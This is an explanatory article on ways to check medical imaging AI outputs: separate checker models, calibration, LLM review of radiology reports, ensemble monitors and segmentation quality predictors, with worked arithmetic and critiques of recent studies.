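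The Checker probably looked more useful than it would be in many clinics because the segmenters it reviewed, BiomedParse, MedSAM and SAM, are general-purpose models. Fang and colleagues report results for six segmenters that teams in a challenge developed specifically for the optic disc and cup. On the challenge's validation photographs, their average error in the ratio was between 0.037 and 0.060, well under the 0.10 that counted as wrong here. With segmenters like these, the Checker would have fewer wrong cards to catch, and its false flags would matter more.

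The ratio would be an imperfect test for glaucoma even if the Checker made no mistakes. When Fang and colleagues used the experts' ratios to separate eyes with glaucoma from eyes without it, the AUROC was 0.88 on one set of 400 photographs and 0.76 on another. The best image classifiers reached 0.98 and 0.88 on the same sets.

### Choosing well or just seeing less

A filter can improve answers even if it judges evidence poorly. If long contexts confuse the Solver, for example, discarding cards at random would also help. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues compare the Checker with a random gate that admits the same number of cards for each patient.

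This splits the Checker's gain over admitting everything into two parts:

- budget term = I(random gate) − I(all cards)
- selection term = I(Checker) − I(random gate)

I is the usable information from the earlier formula, averaged over all cases. The budget term is the effect of seeing fewer cards, and it can be negative. The selection term is the effect of choosing the right ones. Comparing the Checker only with "all cards" would mix the two effects, so the random gate is the fairer baseline.

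| Cards admitted | Glaucoma (balanced accuracy) | Chest X-ray (balanced accuracy) | Medical questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.676 | 65.02 |
| All | 0.627 | 0.821 | 72.31 |
| Random, same number as the Checker | 0.637 | 0.803 | 71.82 |
| Only those the Checker rejected | 0.659 | 0.579 | 69.66 |
| Those the Checker admitted | 0.730 | 0.837 | 72.86 |

On glaucoma, showing the Solver a smaller, random set of cards raised balanced accuracy by 0.010. Choosing the cards well added another 0.093, which was nearly all of the improvement.

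The margins were much smaller on the other two tasks. In the chest X-ray task, which was to recognise pneumonia in 431 children, most of the tools' outputs were useful. Removing cards at random lowered the score by 0.018. The Checker's selection scored 0.034 higher than random removal, which put it only 0.016 ahead of admitting everything. On the medical questions, which came from three public sets, it was 0.55 percentage points ahead of admitting everything. The Checker selected better than chance on both tasks, but someone with generally reliable tools would get most of the benefit in average accuracy by passing every output to the Solver.

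With the rejected cards, the Solver scored lower on chest X-rays than with no cards, as expected if the Checker had picked out the misleading ones. But on glaucoma, it scored slightly higher than with no cards or all cards. If the wrong contours tended to exaggerate the cup, they might have pushed the Solver towards diagnosing glaucoma, and the extra cases it caught could have raised balanced accuracy despite the false alarms. The difference could also be due to chance.

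A builder can estimate the selection term before running the whole system. The method is to show the Solver one card at a time, on cases with known diagnoses, and record how much each card helps or hurts. Zhang and colleagues then use this approximation:

selection term ≈ average over cases of K × Cov(a, v)

K is the number of cards for a patient, a is 1 for an admitted card and 0 for a rejected one, v is the card's usable information on its own, and Cov is the covariance between a and v. Suppose three cards are worth +0.1, +0.2 and −0.9, and the Checker admits the first two. The admitted cards total +0.3, while two cards picked at random would total −0.4 on average. The difference is 0.7, which matches the formula. In general, the formula is only an approximation because cards can interact, for instance when two of them repeat the same fact. The predicted and measured selection terms had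 a rank correlation of 0.86 across 483 versions of the gate on glaucoma and 0.75 across 335 versions on chest X-rays.

### How much the separation contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested in-context judging with a ReAct agent, in which one model calls the tools, judges their outputs and answers within a single context. Using the same Qwen3-VL-8B and tools, the agent had a balanced accuracy of 0.544 on glaucoma, which was 0.092 lower than with no tool outputs and 0.186 lower than the system with the separate Checker. A version in which the Solver called the tools itself and read the raw outputs scored 0.606.

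Zhang and colleagues conclude that judgment has to happen outside the context in which the model answers. Their results support the system as a whole but don't isolate the effect of this separation. The ReAct agent used its original procedure, apparently without the eight-answer vote, and had no separate step for checking cards. The version in which the Solver called the tools used the vote but also lacked a separate checking step. A cleaner experiment would run the same checking instruction on the same cards, once inside the Solver's context and once outside it.

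*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect, though it tests software and technical documents rather than medical images. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work generated by Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. When the same model reviewed the work, its F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the fresh session also left out the original request, so the context wasn't the only thing that changed.

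Using a different model may help more. Song found that one fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 plus one by GPT-5.4, another 2026 model, caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer of this material. A review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, did no better than one by the model that wrote the work.

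*Verification Mirage* provides the strongest evidence against relying on a fresh context. Six small models checked answers to medical image questions in a new session and still accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. All six were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 3.17 times as high when it had produced the answer itself. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the question again didn't solve the problem, because the models repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases.

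The Checker performed much better than this with the same Qwen3-VL-8B, but its task was different. It reviews contours that other models drew, so a bias toward its own errors matters less. It also has a specific line to compare with the photograph, while the models in *Verification Mirage* had to answer much the same question a second time. Using one model to both write and review a diagnosis is closer to the *Verification Mirage* task, even if the review runs in a fresh context.

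*Verification Mirage* also tests a remedy called MirageCheck, which controls what the model receives at each step. After the model has accepted an answer, it answers the question again without access to the first answer. A separate call, without the image, turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about something visible. Another call receives only the image and that question, and records an observation. A final call matches the observation to the two answers without being told which one is under review. Across six models and five datasets, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, against 58.9% for the best alternative tested. This is a clear improvement, but 39.5% is still too high for a safety check.

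It's also unclear how far an untrained reviewer can be trusted on other images. Zhang and colleagues' Checker needed no training, but in *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management*, a critic that worked from a single example in its prompt lowered accuracy on all four datasets. After training on pairs of right and wrong answers, the critic gave the highest accuracy on all four.

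Zhang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model as both Solver and Checker, so their tests don't show whether a stronger Solver would resist wrong cards by itself, or whether a different model would make a better Checker. All the data came from public collections, and the glaucoma photographs came from a single hospital. The tools could make different errors with a clinic's own cameras and patients.

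A drawback of keeping the Checker apart is that it finishes before the Solver starts, so it can't detect whether the Solver misreads an admitted ratio of 0.45 as a sign of glaucoma or leaves it out of the answer. Detecting either error requires another check after the answer is written, with access to both the answer and the admitted cards.

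## Checking a classifier's output

The retinopathy grader outputs five probabilities for the clinic's patient (0.02, 0.05, 0.71, 0.18 and 0.04), but no contour that the reviewer could compare with the photograph. The reviewer has to test the probabilities against other information, such as the grader's past accuracy, the results of other tools or the patient's notes. Once a doctor has read the image, the reviewer can also compare the grader's result with the doctor's report. That comparison comes too late to guide the doctor's reading, but it lets a hospital check thousands of results cheaply.

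### What the score can reveal

Before anyone has read the image, most of the useful checks are arithmetic or fixed rules, and only a few need a language model.

The simplest check is to measure how far the score is from the decision threshold. Suppose the clinic refers a patient when the combined probability of moderate or worse retinopathy reaches 0.50. For this photograph the total is 0.71 + 0.18 + 0.04, or 0.93, well above the threshold. If it were 0.52, a slightly different crop of the same photograph might reverse the decision. A deterministic check can send every case scoring within, say, 0.10 of the threshold to a person, and the clinic can set the width of that band by looking at where the tool's past errors fall. But this catches only errors with scores near the threshold, so it would miss a silent failure at 0.93.

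Thresholds aren't always 0.50. To miss fewer cases, a screening programme may refer patients at 0.20, so a score of 0.25 counts as positive even though the patient is probably healthy. A language model that receives "positive, 0.25" without the threshold could reasonably flag the label and score as inconsistent, so a builder who passes scores to the model should pass the threshold too.

Some diagnostic tools provide no confidence score. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial detector for bleeding inside the skull that sends the hospital only "true" or "false". *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar detector's confidence score as a possible threshold for clinical use.

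Where a score exists, it helps to know whether it is calibrated. In a calibrated tool, about 90% of the cases that score around 0.90 turn out to have the disease. Suppose the clinic looks up 900 past photographs for which it has a specialist's diagnosis:

| Score | Photographs | Average score | Disease confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.08 | 30 (5%) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 32 (32%) |
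| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.90 | 140 (70%) |

This tool is overconfident. Papers often condense such a table into the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the score and the confirmed share, weighted by the number of photographs. Here it is (600 × 0.03 + 100 × 0.18 + 200 × 0.20) / 900, or about 0.08. The gap is much larger, at 0.20, among the high scores, which lead to referrals.

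Calibration describes groups of cases, so nobody can test it on a single output. The live system can only apply a correction worked out in advance, such as replacing a score of 0.90 with 0.70, and ordinary code can do that. If a language model were asked whether 0.90 seems well calibrated, its answer would be a guess.

A correction can also go out of date when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a tool is calibrated in a hospital where 30% of patients have the disease, and then moves to a screening clinic where 5% do. If the disease looks the same in both places, the adjustment is:

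new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the clinic / odds of disease in the hospital)

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The odds of disease are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053, in the clinic and 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, in the hospital. Multiplying 4 by 0.053 / 0.43 gives new odds of about 0.49 in the clinic. This is a probability of 0.33, so the same score on the same photograph now means that the patient is probably healthy.

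### Other tools, the patient's record and the type of image

Code can also detect many contradictions between tools. If the grader's most likely stage is "no retinopathy" but the lesion detector has found a haemorrhage with high confidence, a fixed rule can flag the pair for review. A language model becomes useful when one output is free text, such as when a report-writing tool describes "scattered dot haemorrhages" and the reviewer has to work out whether that fits the grade.

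A language model is most useful for checking a classifier's result against the patient's record. A letter from two years ago might mention laser treatment for advanced retinopathy in the same eye, which would make a result of "no retinopathy" suspicious. Code can compare the result with a coded diagnosis, but it can't do much with a letter. However, another letter might concern the other eye, and any new disease will contradict an earlier normal examination. A contradiction is therefore a reason to look again, but it doesn't show whether the result or the record is wrong.

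The last live check is whether the image is of a kind the tool was built for. The file's header usually records details such as the type of scan, the body part and the scanner, and code can use the header to stop a child's X-ray from reaching a tool for adults. But headers can be wrong, for example when someone files a picture of the outer eye as a fundus photograph. A vision-language model could detect that error, as could a small model trained for the purpose, which would be cheaper to run. Neither is likely to detect that a photograph came from a camera on which the tool does badly, so the clinic also needs a record of the tool's errors on each camera.

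### Learning which tool to trust

When two classifiers disagree, siding with the one that has the better record is a sensible bet, but a reviewer that always does so catches none of that classifier's errors. Suppose tool A answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and tool B 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when A is right and B is wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or when A is wrong and B is right (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). A is therefore right in 0.27 / 0.34, or 79%, of the disagreements.

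A finer rule would trust different tools for different questions. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained an agent to learn this kind of rule for chest X-rays. The agent is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model from 2025, which can consult two medical models from the same year, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. When the two medical models gave different answers during training, the researchers prompted the agent to pick one at random so that it wouldn't always favour the answer with the longer explanation. Reinforcement learning then gave the agent 1 point for a correct final answer, plus 0.1 for each of two formatting requirements it met. Over many attempts, the agent could learn which tool tends to be right for each kind of question and image.

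Huai and colleagues tested the agent on 618 multiple-choice questions from CheXbench, training it on two-thirds of the questions and testing it on the rest, in rotation. It answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu alone, 66.7% for MedGemma alone, and 69.3% for an untrained agent that combined their answers.

The most important result for a reviewer is that the trained agent chose the right tool in 63.8% of the questions where the tools disagreed and one was right, compared with 57.5% for the best untrained method. The percentages fit a total of 174 questions, so the trained agent got 11 more right. Judging from the two tools' overall accuracy, always trusting Lingshu would have scored about 56% on these questions. In the largest of CheXbench's three parts, where the tools were almost equally accurate, the trained agent chose correctly in 67 of 119 conflicts, one more than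 the best untrained method. Both tools appear to have been wrong on about 108 of the 618 questions, which no choice between them could have fixed.

A learned rule can also fail on images from a source that didn't supply its training data. *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used six chest X-ray classifiers to decide whether a named condition was present. One of its baselines picks a single tool for each condition. This baseline was right about 80% of the time on test images from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied the training data. On RSNA, a collection of pneumonia cases, its accuracy fell to 49.2%. Its scores there are identical to those of CheXagent, one of the six tools, so it evidently chose CheXagent for pneumonia. On the same images, another tool, MedKLIP, was right 71.4% of the time, and a majority vote of the tools was right 74.5% of the time.

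To build a system that decides case by case, Gan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to consult the tools, look at the X-ray and give its own probability, p, that the condition is present. The main reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it isn't. An answer of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the patient has the condition and 0.19 otherwise, which discourages overconfidence. The model also gained 0.1 for being right when most of the tools were wrong, and lost 0.1 for being wrong when most were right. Training concentrated on X-rays on which the tools disagreed, since the model can learn little about choosing between tools when they all agree.

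| Method | Average accuracy over six collections |
|---|---|
| Trained agent | 82.2% |
| Majority vote (ties count as negative) | 77.6% |
| Best single tool (CheXzero) | 74.7% |
| One tool per condition | 73.4% |
| Logistic regression on the tools' scores | 71.6% |

Logistic regression gives each tool a fixed weight, so its poor result suggests that the agent learned something more flexible than a set of weights. But accuracy makes all these methods look better than they are, because many of the X-rays don't show the condition. The agent's average F1 score was 0.578, against 0.528 for the majority vote. Hulu-Med, a larger medical vision-language model that Gan and colleagues tested without any tools, reached an average accuracy of 78.9%, so some of the agent's lead over the tools might disappear with a stronger model. Builders may find it more useful that, on three of the collections, limiting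 the agent to three tools per case instead of six only lowered its accuracy from 77.8% to 77.6%.

Trust learned in this way gives the reviewer a better starting estimate, but the reviewer also needs evidence about the current image, such as the signs that CXRAgent's planner lists for and against a claim. If the reviewer knows only that Lingshu answers 70% of questions correctly, or even 70% of questions about the heart, it can't tell whether the current answer is among the 30% that are wrong. Without evidence about the image, a reviewer that has learned to trust a tool may defer to it when it is wrong.

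### Comparing the tool with the radiologist's report

Checking the tool's result is easier after a radiologist has read the scan, because the language model can use the radiologist's report instead of the image. The model decides whether the report describes the condition, and code compares that answer with the tool's result.

Flanders and colleagues used language models to check a diagnostic tool's output on 29,766 head CTs from fourteen hospitals, taken between July 2024 and April 2025. The tool, made by Viz.ai, had flagged bleeding in 1,469 of them (4.9%). Nine language models read the "impression", the short conclusion at the end of each report, and returned true or false for acute bleeding inside the skull. Eight were open models that ran on the hospital's own computers, and the ninth was GPT-4o. The study also combined the open models' answers into a consensus, which was positive when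 at least four of the eight found bleeding.

Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the impressions themselves. These included all the cases in which the consensus disagreed with the tool, plus a small sample in which it agreed. They judged 236 impressions (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, for example because the text only reported "no change". The remaining 1,490 gave the following results for some of the models:

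| Reader of the report | Accuracy | Reports of bleeding recognised | Reports without bleeding recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (2024) | 51% | 55% | 45% |
| Consensus of eight open models | 65% | 88% | 37% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 79% | 85% | 72% |

These scores are low for a reading task, but the sample consists mostly of disputed cases. When the consensus and the tool give opposite answers, only one can match the report, so an accuracy of 65% for the consensus means that about a third of the tool's apparent errors were misreadings by the language models. One cause was the prompt, which asked for "intracranial" bleeding without saying what that excludes. The models often counted bruises and swelling of the scalp, which is outside the skull.

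Misreadings like these can make a good tool look bad. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a bleed and the tool finds 450 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. If the language model reads those 500 reports correctly but also finds bleeding in 3% of the other 9,500, it adds 285 bleeds that don't exist. The tool correctly flags none of these 285 patients, so its measured sensitivity drops to 450 / 785, or 57%. Correcting such an estimate requires good figures for the language model's error rates.

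The choice of language model also changed the tool's measured performance. Precision here is the share of the tool's positive results that the reference confirms. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures agreement between two sets of yes-or-no labels, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Reference for judging the tool | Tool's sensitivity | Tool's precision | MCC |
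|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% | 0.52 |
| Three best models | 53% | 62% | 0.56 |
| Consensus of eight open models | 46% | 74% | 0.56 |
| All nine models (at least five agree) | 50% | 71% | 0.57 |

Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is a more reliable reference than a single one, partly because the groups had a higher MCC than GPT-4o. But the MCC in this table measures agreement with the tool being tested, so a reference that copied the tool's mistakes would score even higher. Against the human readers, the consensus had an MCC of only 0.29, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4o. That comparison is also unfair, because the readers mainly reviewed cases where the consensus disagreed with the tool, and the consensus's errors would tend to be concentrated in those cases. Having the readers review a random sample of reports would have allowed a fair comparison.

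Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues reported much more accurate reading of radiology reports in a larger 2025 study, which *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* summarises. The study covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices, and a detector made by Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, read the reports. Radiologists who couldn't see the detector's outputs then reviewed 200 randomly chosen flagged scans, and GPT-4 Turbo had classified 199 of the 200 reports correctly. Its one error involved a report that described the bleed outside the impression section.

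The gap between 199 out of 200 and GPT-4o's 78% is probably due mostly to the prompts and the samples, not the models. The prompt in the larger study had been refined on more than 1,000 reports beforehand, and a random sample of flagged scans contains fewer awkward reports than a collection of disputes.

The detector performed worse than the language model. Carey reports 60% agreement between the detector and the radiologists' reports in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*. Most of the disagreements were false alarms; *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* counts 71. But seven were real bleeds that the detector found and the radiologists missed, mostly during night shifts in emergency departments. A monitor that uses the radiologist's report as the correct answer would have counted all seven as errors by the detector.

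The study also found that the odds of a flag being false were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on those from GE Medical Systems, and nearly four times as high when the image contained artefacts. The file header records the scanner's make, so a fixed rule could improve the live check by warning the reader about flags on images from Philips scanners.

All 200 scans came from the flagged group, so they contain no information about bleeds the detector missed. About 65% of the sampled flags were correct, which suggests roughly 8,750 real bleeds among the 13,569 flagged scans. The other 319,240 scans had no flag. If 0.1% of those contained a bleed, the detector's sensitivity would be about 96%, and if 1% did, it would be about 73%. The sample of 200 would look the same in both cases. For the same reason, the radiologists' reported sensitivity of 93.6% applies only to bleeds the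 detector had already flagged.

### How far the report can stand in for the truth

In both studies, the radiologists could see the tool's result when they wrote their reports. The reports are therefore not an independent reference for testing the tool, a problem that Flanders and colleagues acknowledge as incorporation bias. The larger study found one clear instance in 200 cases, in which a radiologist went along with a false alarm. There could be others, since a report looks the same whether the radiologist followed the tool or agreed with it independently.

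Evidence from a longer period suggests the effect could be larger. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, while a hospital system introduced an AI detector. The radiologists rejected 30% of the detector's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned which positive results were right or become more willing to defer to the detector, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet tell which.

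A monitor based on reports would have recorded this as a rise in the detector's precision from 70% to 88%, although the detector's core functions had not changed. The measured precision would also have depended on which radiologists were on duty, because some rejected half of the detector's positive results and others accepted nearly all of them. A hospital could tell the two explanations apart by having radiologists read a random share of scans before seeing the tool's result.

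Radiologists' reports can also be wrong without any influence from the tool. DOTmed, a medical news site, describes a study of another lung-clot detector in which adjudicators reviewed the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed. They sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where only the AI had flagged a clot and 89.8% of cases where only the radiologist had reported one. The report is thus a good guide when the two disagree, but it was still wrong in about 10% to 14% of these cases, depending on the type of disagreement.

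Imperfect reports are less of a problem if the aim is to notice change. *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence*, a study that Aidoc presents on its website, tracked how often a language model's reading of the report differed from a lung-clot detector's result. There were 373 discrepancies in 11,999 scans (3.1%). A drop of 2–3% in the detector's specificity doubled or tripled the number of discrepancies, which the monitoring could detect within about three weeks. This works as long as the errors in the reports stay roughly constant. A gradual shift in the radiologists' behaviour, like the one over the lung-clot detector's first two years, could hide a decline in the tool or look like an improvement.

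The same study shows that a check after the report can still help individual patients. In 111 cases, the detector flagged a clot but the language model found none in the report. The system sent alerts for the 29 of these cases in which the radiologist hadn't engaged with the detector's result, and four of the alerts were for real clots that the report had missed.

### A monitor without a language model

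A hospital can also check a classifier with other classifiers. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, a set of five image networks trained to detect bleeding on head CTs. Each network analyzes the same scan as the commercial tool, and the monitor reports how many of the five results match the tool's. It doesn't need a radiologist's report or access to the tool's inner workings, so its result can be ready before a radiologist opens the scan.

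The test used 2,919 head CTs from Stanford, with a known correct answer for every scan, including those the tool hadn't flagged. The tool was wrong on 592 of the scans.

| Tool's result | All five networks agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right (2,327 scans) | 1,479 | 848 |
| Wrong (592 scans) | 138 | 454 |

If any disagreement counts as a flag, the monitor has a catch rate of 77% and a false-flag rate of 36%. It would send 45% of all scans for a closer look, which is a lot for a busy department.

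The published counts imply that the tool flagged 843 scans, 60 of them (7%) wrongly, and missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds. Someone who reviewed only the flagged scans would have considered the tool excellent, because they would not have seen any of the bleeds it missed.

To reduce false flags, Fang, Johnston and colleagues set stricter rules. A positive result from the tool counts as doubtful if no more than two of the five networks agree with it, and a negative result only if none do. They then estimated the effect of having radiologists re-read the doubtful cases, assuming the radiologists were always right. For positive results, accuracy would improve by a relative 4.7% in a population where 30% of patients have a bleed and by a relative 38% where 5% do, with unnecessary re-reads below 1% in both. The gain is larger in the second population because false alarms make up a larger share of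 the tool's positive results when bleeds are rare.

Negative results are harder to check. If 5% of patients have bleeds, re-reading the doubtful negatives would improve accuracy by only 0.41%, while 1.4% of cases would be re-read unnecessarily. The rate in Stanford's emergency department is similar, with bleeds on 6.5% of head CTs. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed bleed does, which accuracy doesn't measure.

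The monitor's worst failures are the 138 errors on which all five networks agreed with the tool. Most involved very small bleeds or features that look like bleeding, such as calcium deposits and tumours. The networks and the tool are all image classifiers trained for the same task, so they tend to misclassify the same scans. By the same counts, 117 of the 138 errors were missed bleeds, and in each case the monitor would have prompted the radiologist to be more confident in a wrong result.

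A language model that compares the result with the patient's history or a later report might catch some of these cases because it uses different information. None of these studies ran both kinds of monitor on the same scans. Flanders and colleagues thought using several image models would be the ideal way to check a commercial tool, but too expensive. A language model that reads reports needs little more than a new prompt for each condition, whereas the ensemble needs labelled scans for every new task, and its gains levelled off only after about 10,000 of them. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ensemble also performed unevenly across sexes, age groups and racial groups. A hospital would therefore have to check its catch rate separately for each group.

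## Checking a segmentation

The reviewing model can compare a mask directly with the image, but it has to judge where the edge is. An error of only a few pixels can change the measurement the clinic needs.

### How a small error changes a measurement

Suppose a patient's photograph shows an optic disc 100 pixels high with a cup 61 pixels high, so the true cup-to-disc ratio is 0.61. The segmenter outlines the disc correctly but draws the cup only 50 pixels high, with its outline 5.5 pixels too far in at both the top and the bottom. The ratio falls to 0.50, an error of 0.11, which exceeds the 0.10 that Zhang and colleagues allowed in their glaucoma tests.

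As with the stretched cup in the earlier example, the Dice score still looks acceptable. If both cups are circles with the same centre, their areas are proportional to the squares of their heights, and the overlap is the whole of the smaller circle:

Dice = 2 × 50² / (50² + 61²) = 5,000 / 6,221 = 0.80

Suppose the segmenter draws a cup of the right size, but 10 pixels too far to the left. The Dice score is 0.79, almost the same as before, but the cup's height hasn't changed, so the ratio is still 0.61. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the clinic will measure from the mask.

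Dice also depends on the size of the structure. If the segmenter draws the edge of the disc 5.5 pixels too far in all the way round, the disc's Dice score is 0.88, which is higher than the cup's score for an error of the same distance. Using one minimum score for every structure would therefore be stricter on small ones.

The right boundary sometimes depends on convention. *SERA* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites radiotherapy guidelines that include branches of the portal vein in the outline of the liver. The vein looks different from the liver tissue around it, so a reviewer that doesn't know the convention could flag a correct mask as wrong.

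### Geometry, volume and a second segmenter

Deterministic checks need the least computation. Code can confirm that the cup is a single piece without holes, lies inside the disc, and is within the size range for past patients. On a CT or MRI scan, code can also compare neighbouring slices, since an organ doesn't normally disappear for one slice and then reappear. These rules catch gross failures, such as an empty mask or a stray fragment. The 50-pixel cup would pass them all, because a ratio of 0.50 is quite normal.

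A language model shouldn't replace code for this kind of check. Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, tested radiotherapy planning systems on 30 patients, using the commercial language model Terra. A planning script preceded by a language-model review made 95.4% of its decisions correctly, and a full language-model agent made 92.1%. But in some cases, overlapping structures contradicted the plan's requirements, and finding the conflict took arithmetic on the anatomy. The script with review escalated only 50% of those cases, and the agent only 25%.

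Running a second segmenter takes more computation, but it produces a separate mask from the same image. Code calculates the Dice score between the two masks and flags the case if the overlap is low. As with classifiers, though, the two segmenters can share an error. If the second one draws the cup 52 pixels high, both cups are wrong even though the Dice score between them is 0.96.

An and colleagues tested a related method, RaMA, on nine collections of CT and MRI scans. Three segmenters redraw the mask, and any area that most of them add or remove counts as a suspected error. About 72% of the slices RaMA flagged contained an error, but it flagged only 33% of the slices that had one. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, chose which slices to redraw, so some of the misses may have come from its choices rather than from the segmenters agreeing.

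### A trained quality predictor

A quality predictor estimates the Dice score of a new mask without a reference mask. Developers train it on masks whose scores they know. *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) describes SegAE, a predictor that covers 142 anatomical structures on CT. SegAE takes a slice, the mask and the name of the structure. The name helps because neighbouring vertebrae, for instance, look alike, and a mask that outlines the wrong one perfectly is still useless. SegAE contains the image and text encoders of a vision-language model, but it returns only a number.

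Training a predictor like this requires many masks of varying quality. Chen and colleagues got them by saving a segmentation model at ten points during its training, as its masks improved from poor to good. Code scored each mask against the reference, which produced over four million pairs of images and masks without anyone grading them by hand. SegAE's predictions had a correlation of 0.902 with the true Dice scores, and it took 0.06 seconds to assess a 3D mask.

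The correlation would probably be lower in a clinic. The four million pairs came from just 50 CT scans, and about ten of those supplied the test set. On scans from another collection, the correlation was 0.850 for masks that the researchers had shrunk and 0.775 for masks they had enlarged.

The test masks also ranged from very bad to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Suppose their true Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and each prediction is the true score plus a random error. A correlation of 0.902 then implies a typical error of about 0.12. The scores of a good segmenter's masks vary much less. If their standard deviation were 0.05, the same typical error would give a correlation of only about 0.39. SegAE could still pick out a very bad mask, but it would be poor at telling a mask that scores 0.85 from one that scores 0.92.

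A predicted score is also not enough for the clinic to decide what to do. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* points out that such methods don't specify what fraction of errors would remain unseen at a given cut-off. The clinic has to work that out from its own masks. If it has 200 masks with expert references, it can find the cut-off that flags 90% of the wrong ones and count how many correct ones that cut-off also flags.

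Dice is the wrong thing to predict for the glaucoma question, because even a perfect Dice predictor would give almost the same score to the shrunken cup, which makes the ratio wrong, and to the shifted cup, which doesn't. A developer could instead train the network to predict the error in the ratio. Other predictors, such as QCResUNet, mark the pixels that are probably wrong, which gives a person somewhere to look. An and colleagues note that QCResUNet can be less accurate at locating errors when the mask is already good and the remaining errors are small.

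### A general model looking at the overlay

A general vision-language model needs no training on scored masks and can comment on any structure that someone names. The most encouraging evidence for using one comes from *Vision-Language Models as Zero-Annotation Oracles in Histopathology*, a June 2026 study by Jain, Buzzanca and colleagues. They took 96 expert-checked masks that separate tissue from blank background on microscope slides from kidney transplants, deliberately corrupted them, and asked three Gemini models and three people to grade them.

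Each model received the image and a copy with the mask drawn on it, then graded the mask's precision (the share of the marked area that is tissue) and recall (the share of the tissue that the mask covers). The four grades were at least 95%, 80–95%, 50–80% and below 50%. The 96 masks were divided equally among the 16 possible pairs of grades, so guessing would get both grades right about 6% of the time.

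| Reviewer | Precision grade right | Recall grade right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.2% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.1% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 88.5% | 63.5% |
| Best person | 72.9% | 85.4% | 64.6% |
| Average of three people | 72.6% | 81.6% | 61.5% |

The margins of error are about nine percentage points, so the models did roughly as well as the people, but not clearly better. When both estimated precision as a percentage, the people were closer, with an average error of 5.6 points against 7.0 for the models.

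Grades this coarse would be enough to catch the 50-pixel cup. It lies wholly inside the true cup, so its precision is 100%. Its recall is 50² / 61², or 67%, which falls in the third grade. However, tissue on a blank slide has a much clearer edge than the cup in a fundus photograph. Jain and colleagues describe their task as ordinary visual recognition that needs no knowledge of pathology.

*Beyond Pixel Agreement* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used real segmentation errors and experts' decisions on whether to accept or reject each mask. The prompt told the model to consider the expected anatomy, the contour and any missed or extra tissue, then score the mask's usability. On 96 overlays from CT, MRI and PET-CT scans, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) agreed with the experts 78.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 383 other overlays.

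The general model's apparent advantage over the trained classifiers is doubtful. The published precision and recall figures fit 58 positive cases for the language models and 39 for the classifiers, although they should all have been judging the same 96 masks. A few hundred overlays is also very little training data for an image classifier.

The language models also differ greatly in ways that accuracy doesn't show. If "accept" is the positive label, it follows from the figures that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 25 of 38 unacceptable masks and wrongly flagged 8 of 58 acceptable ones. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was less accurate overall, but it caught 33 of the 38 unacceptable masks and wrongly flagged 24 acceptable ones. A clinic that worried most about missed errors might prefer GPT-4o.

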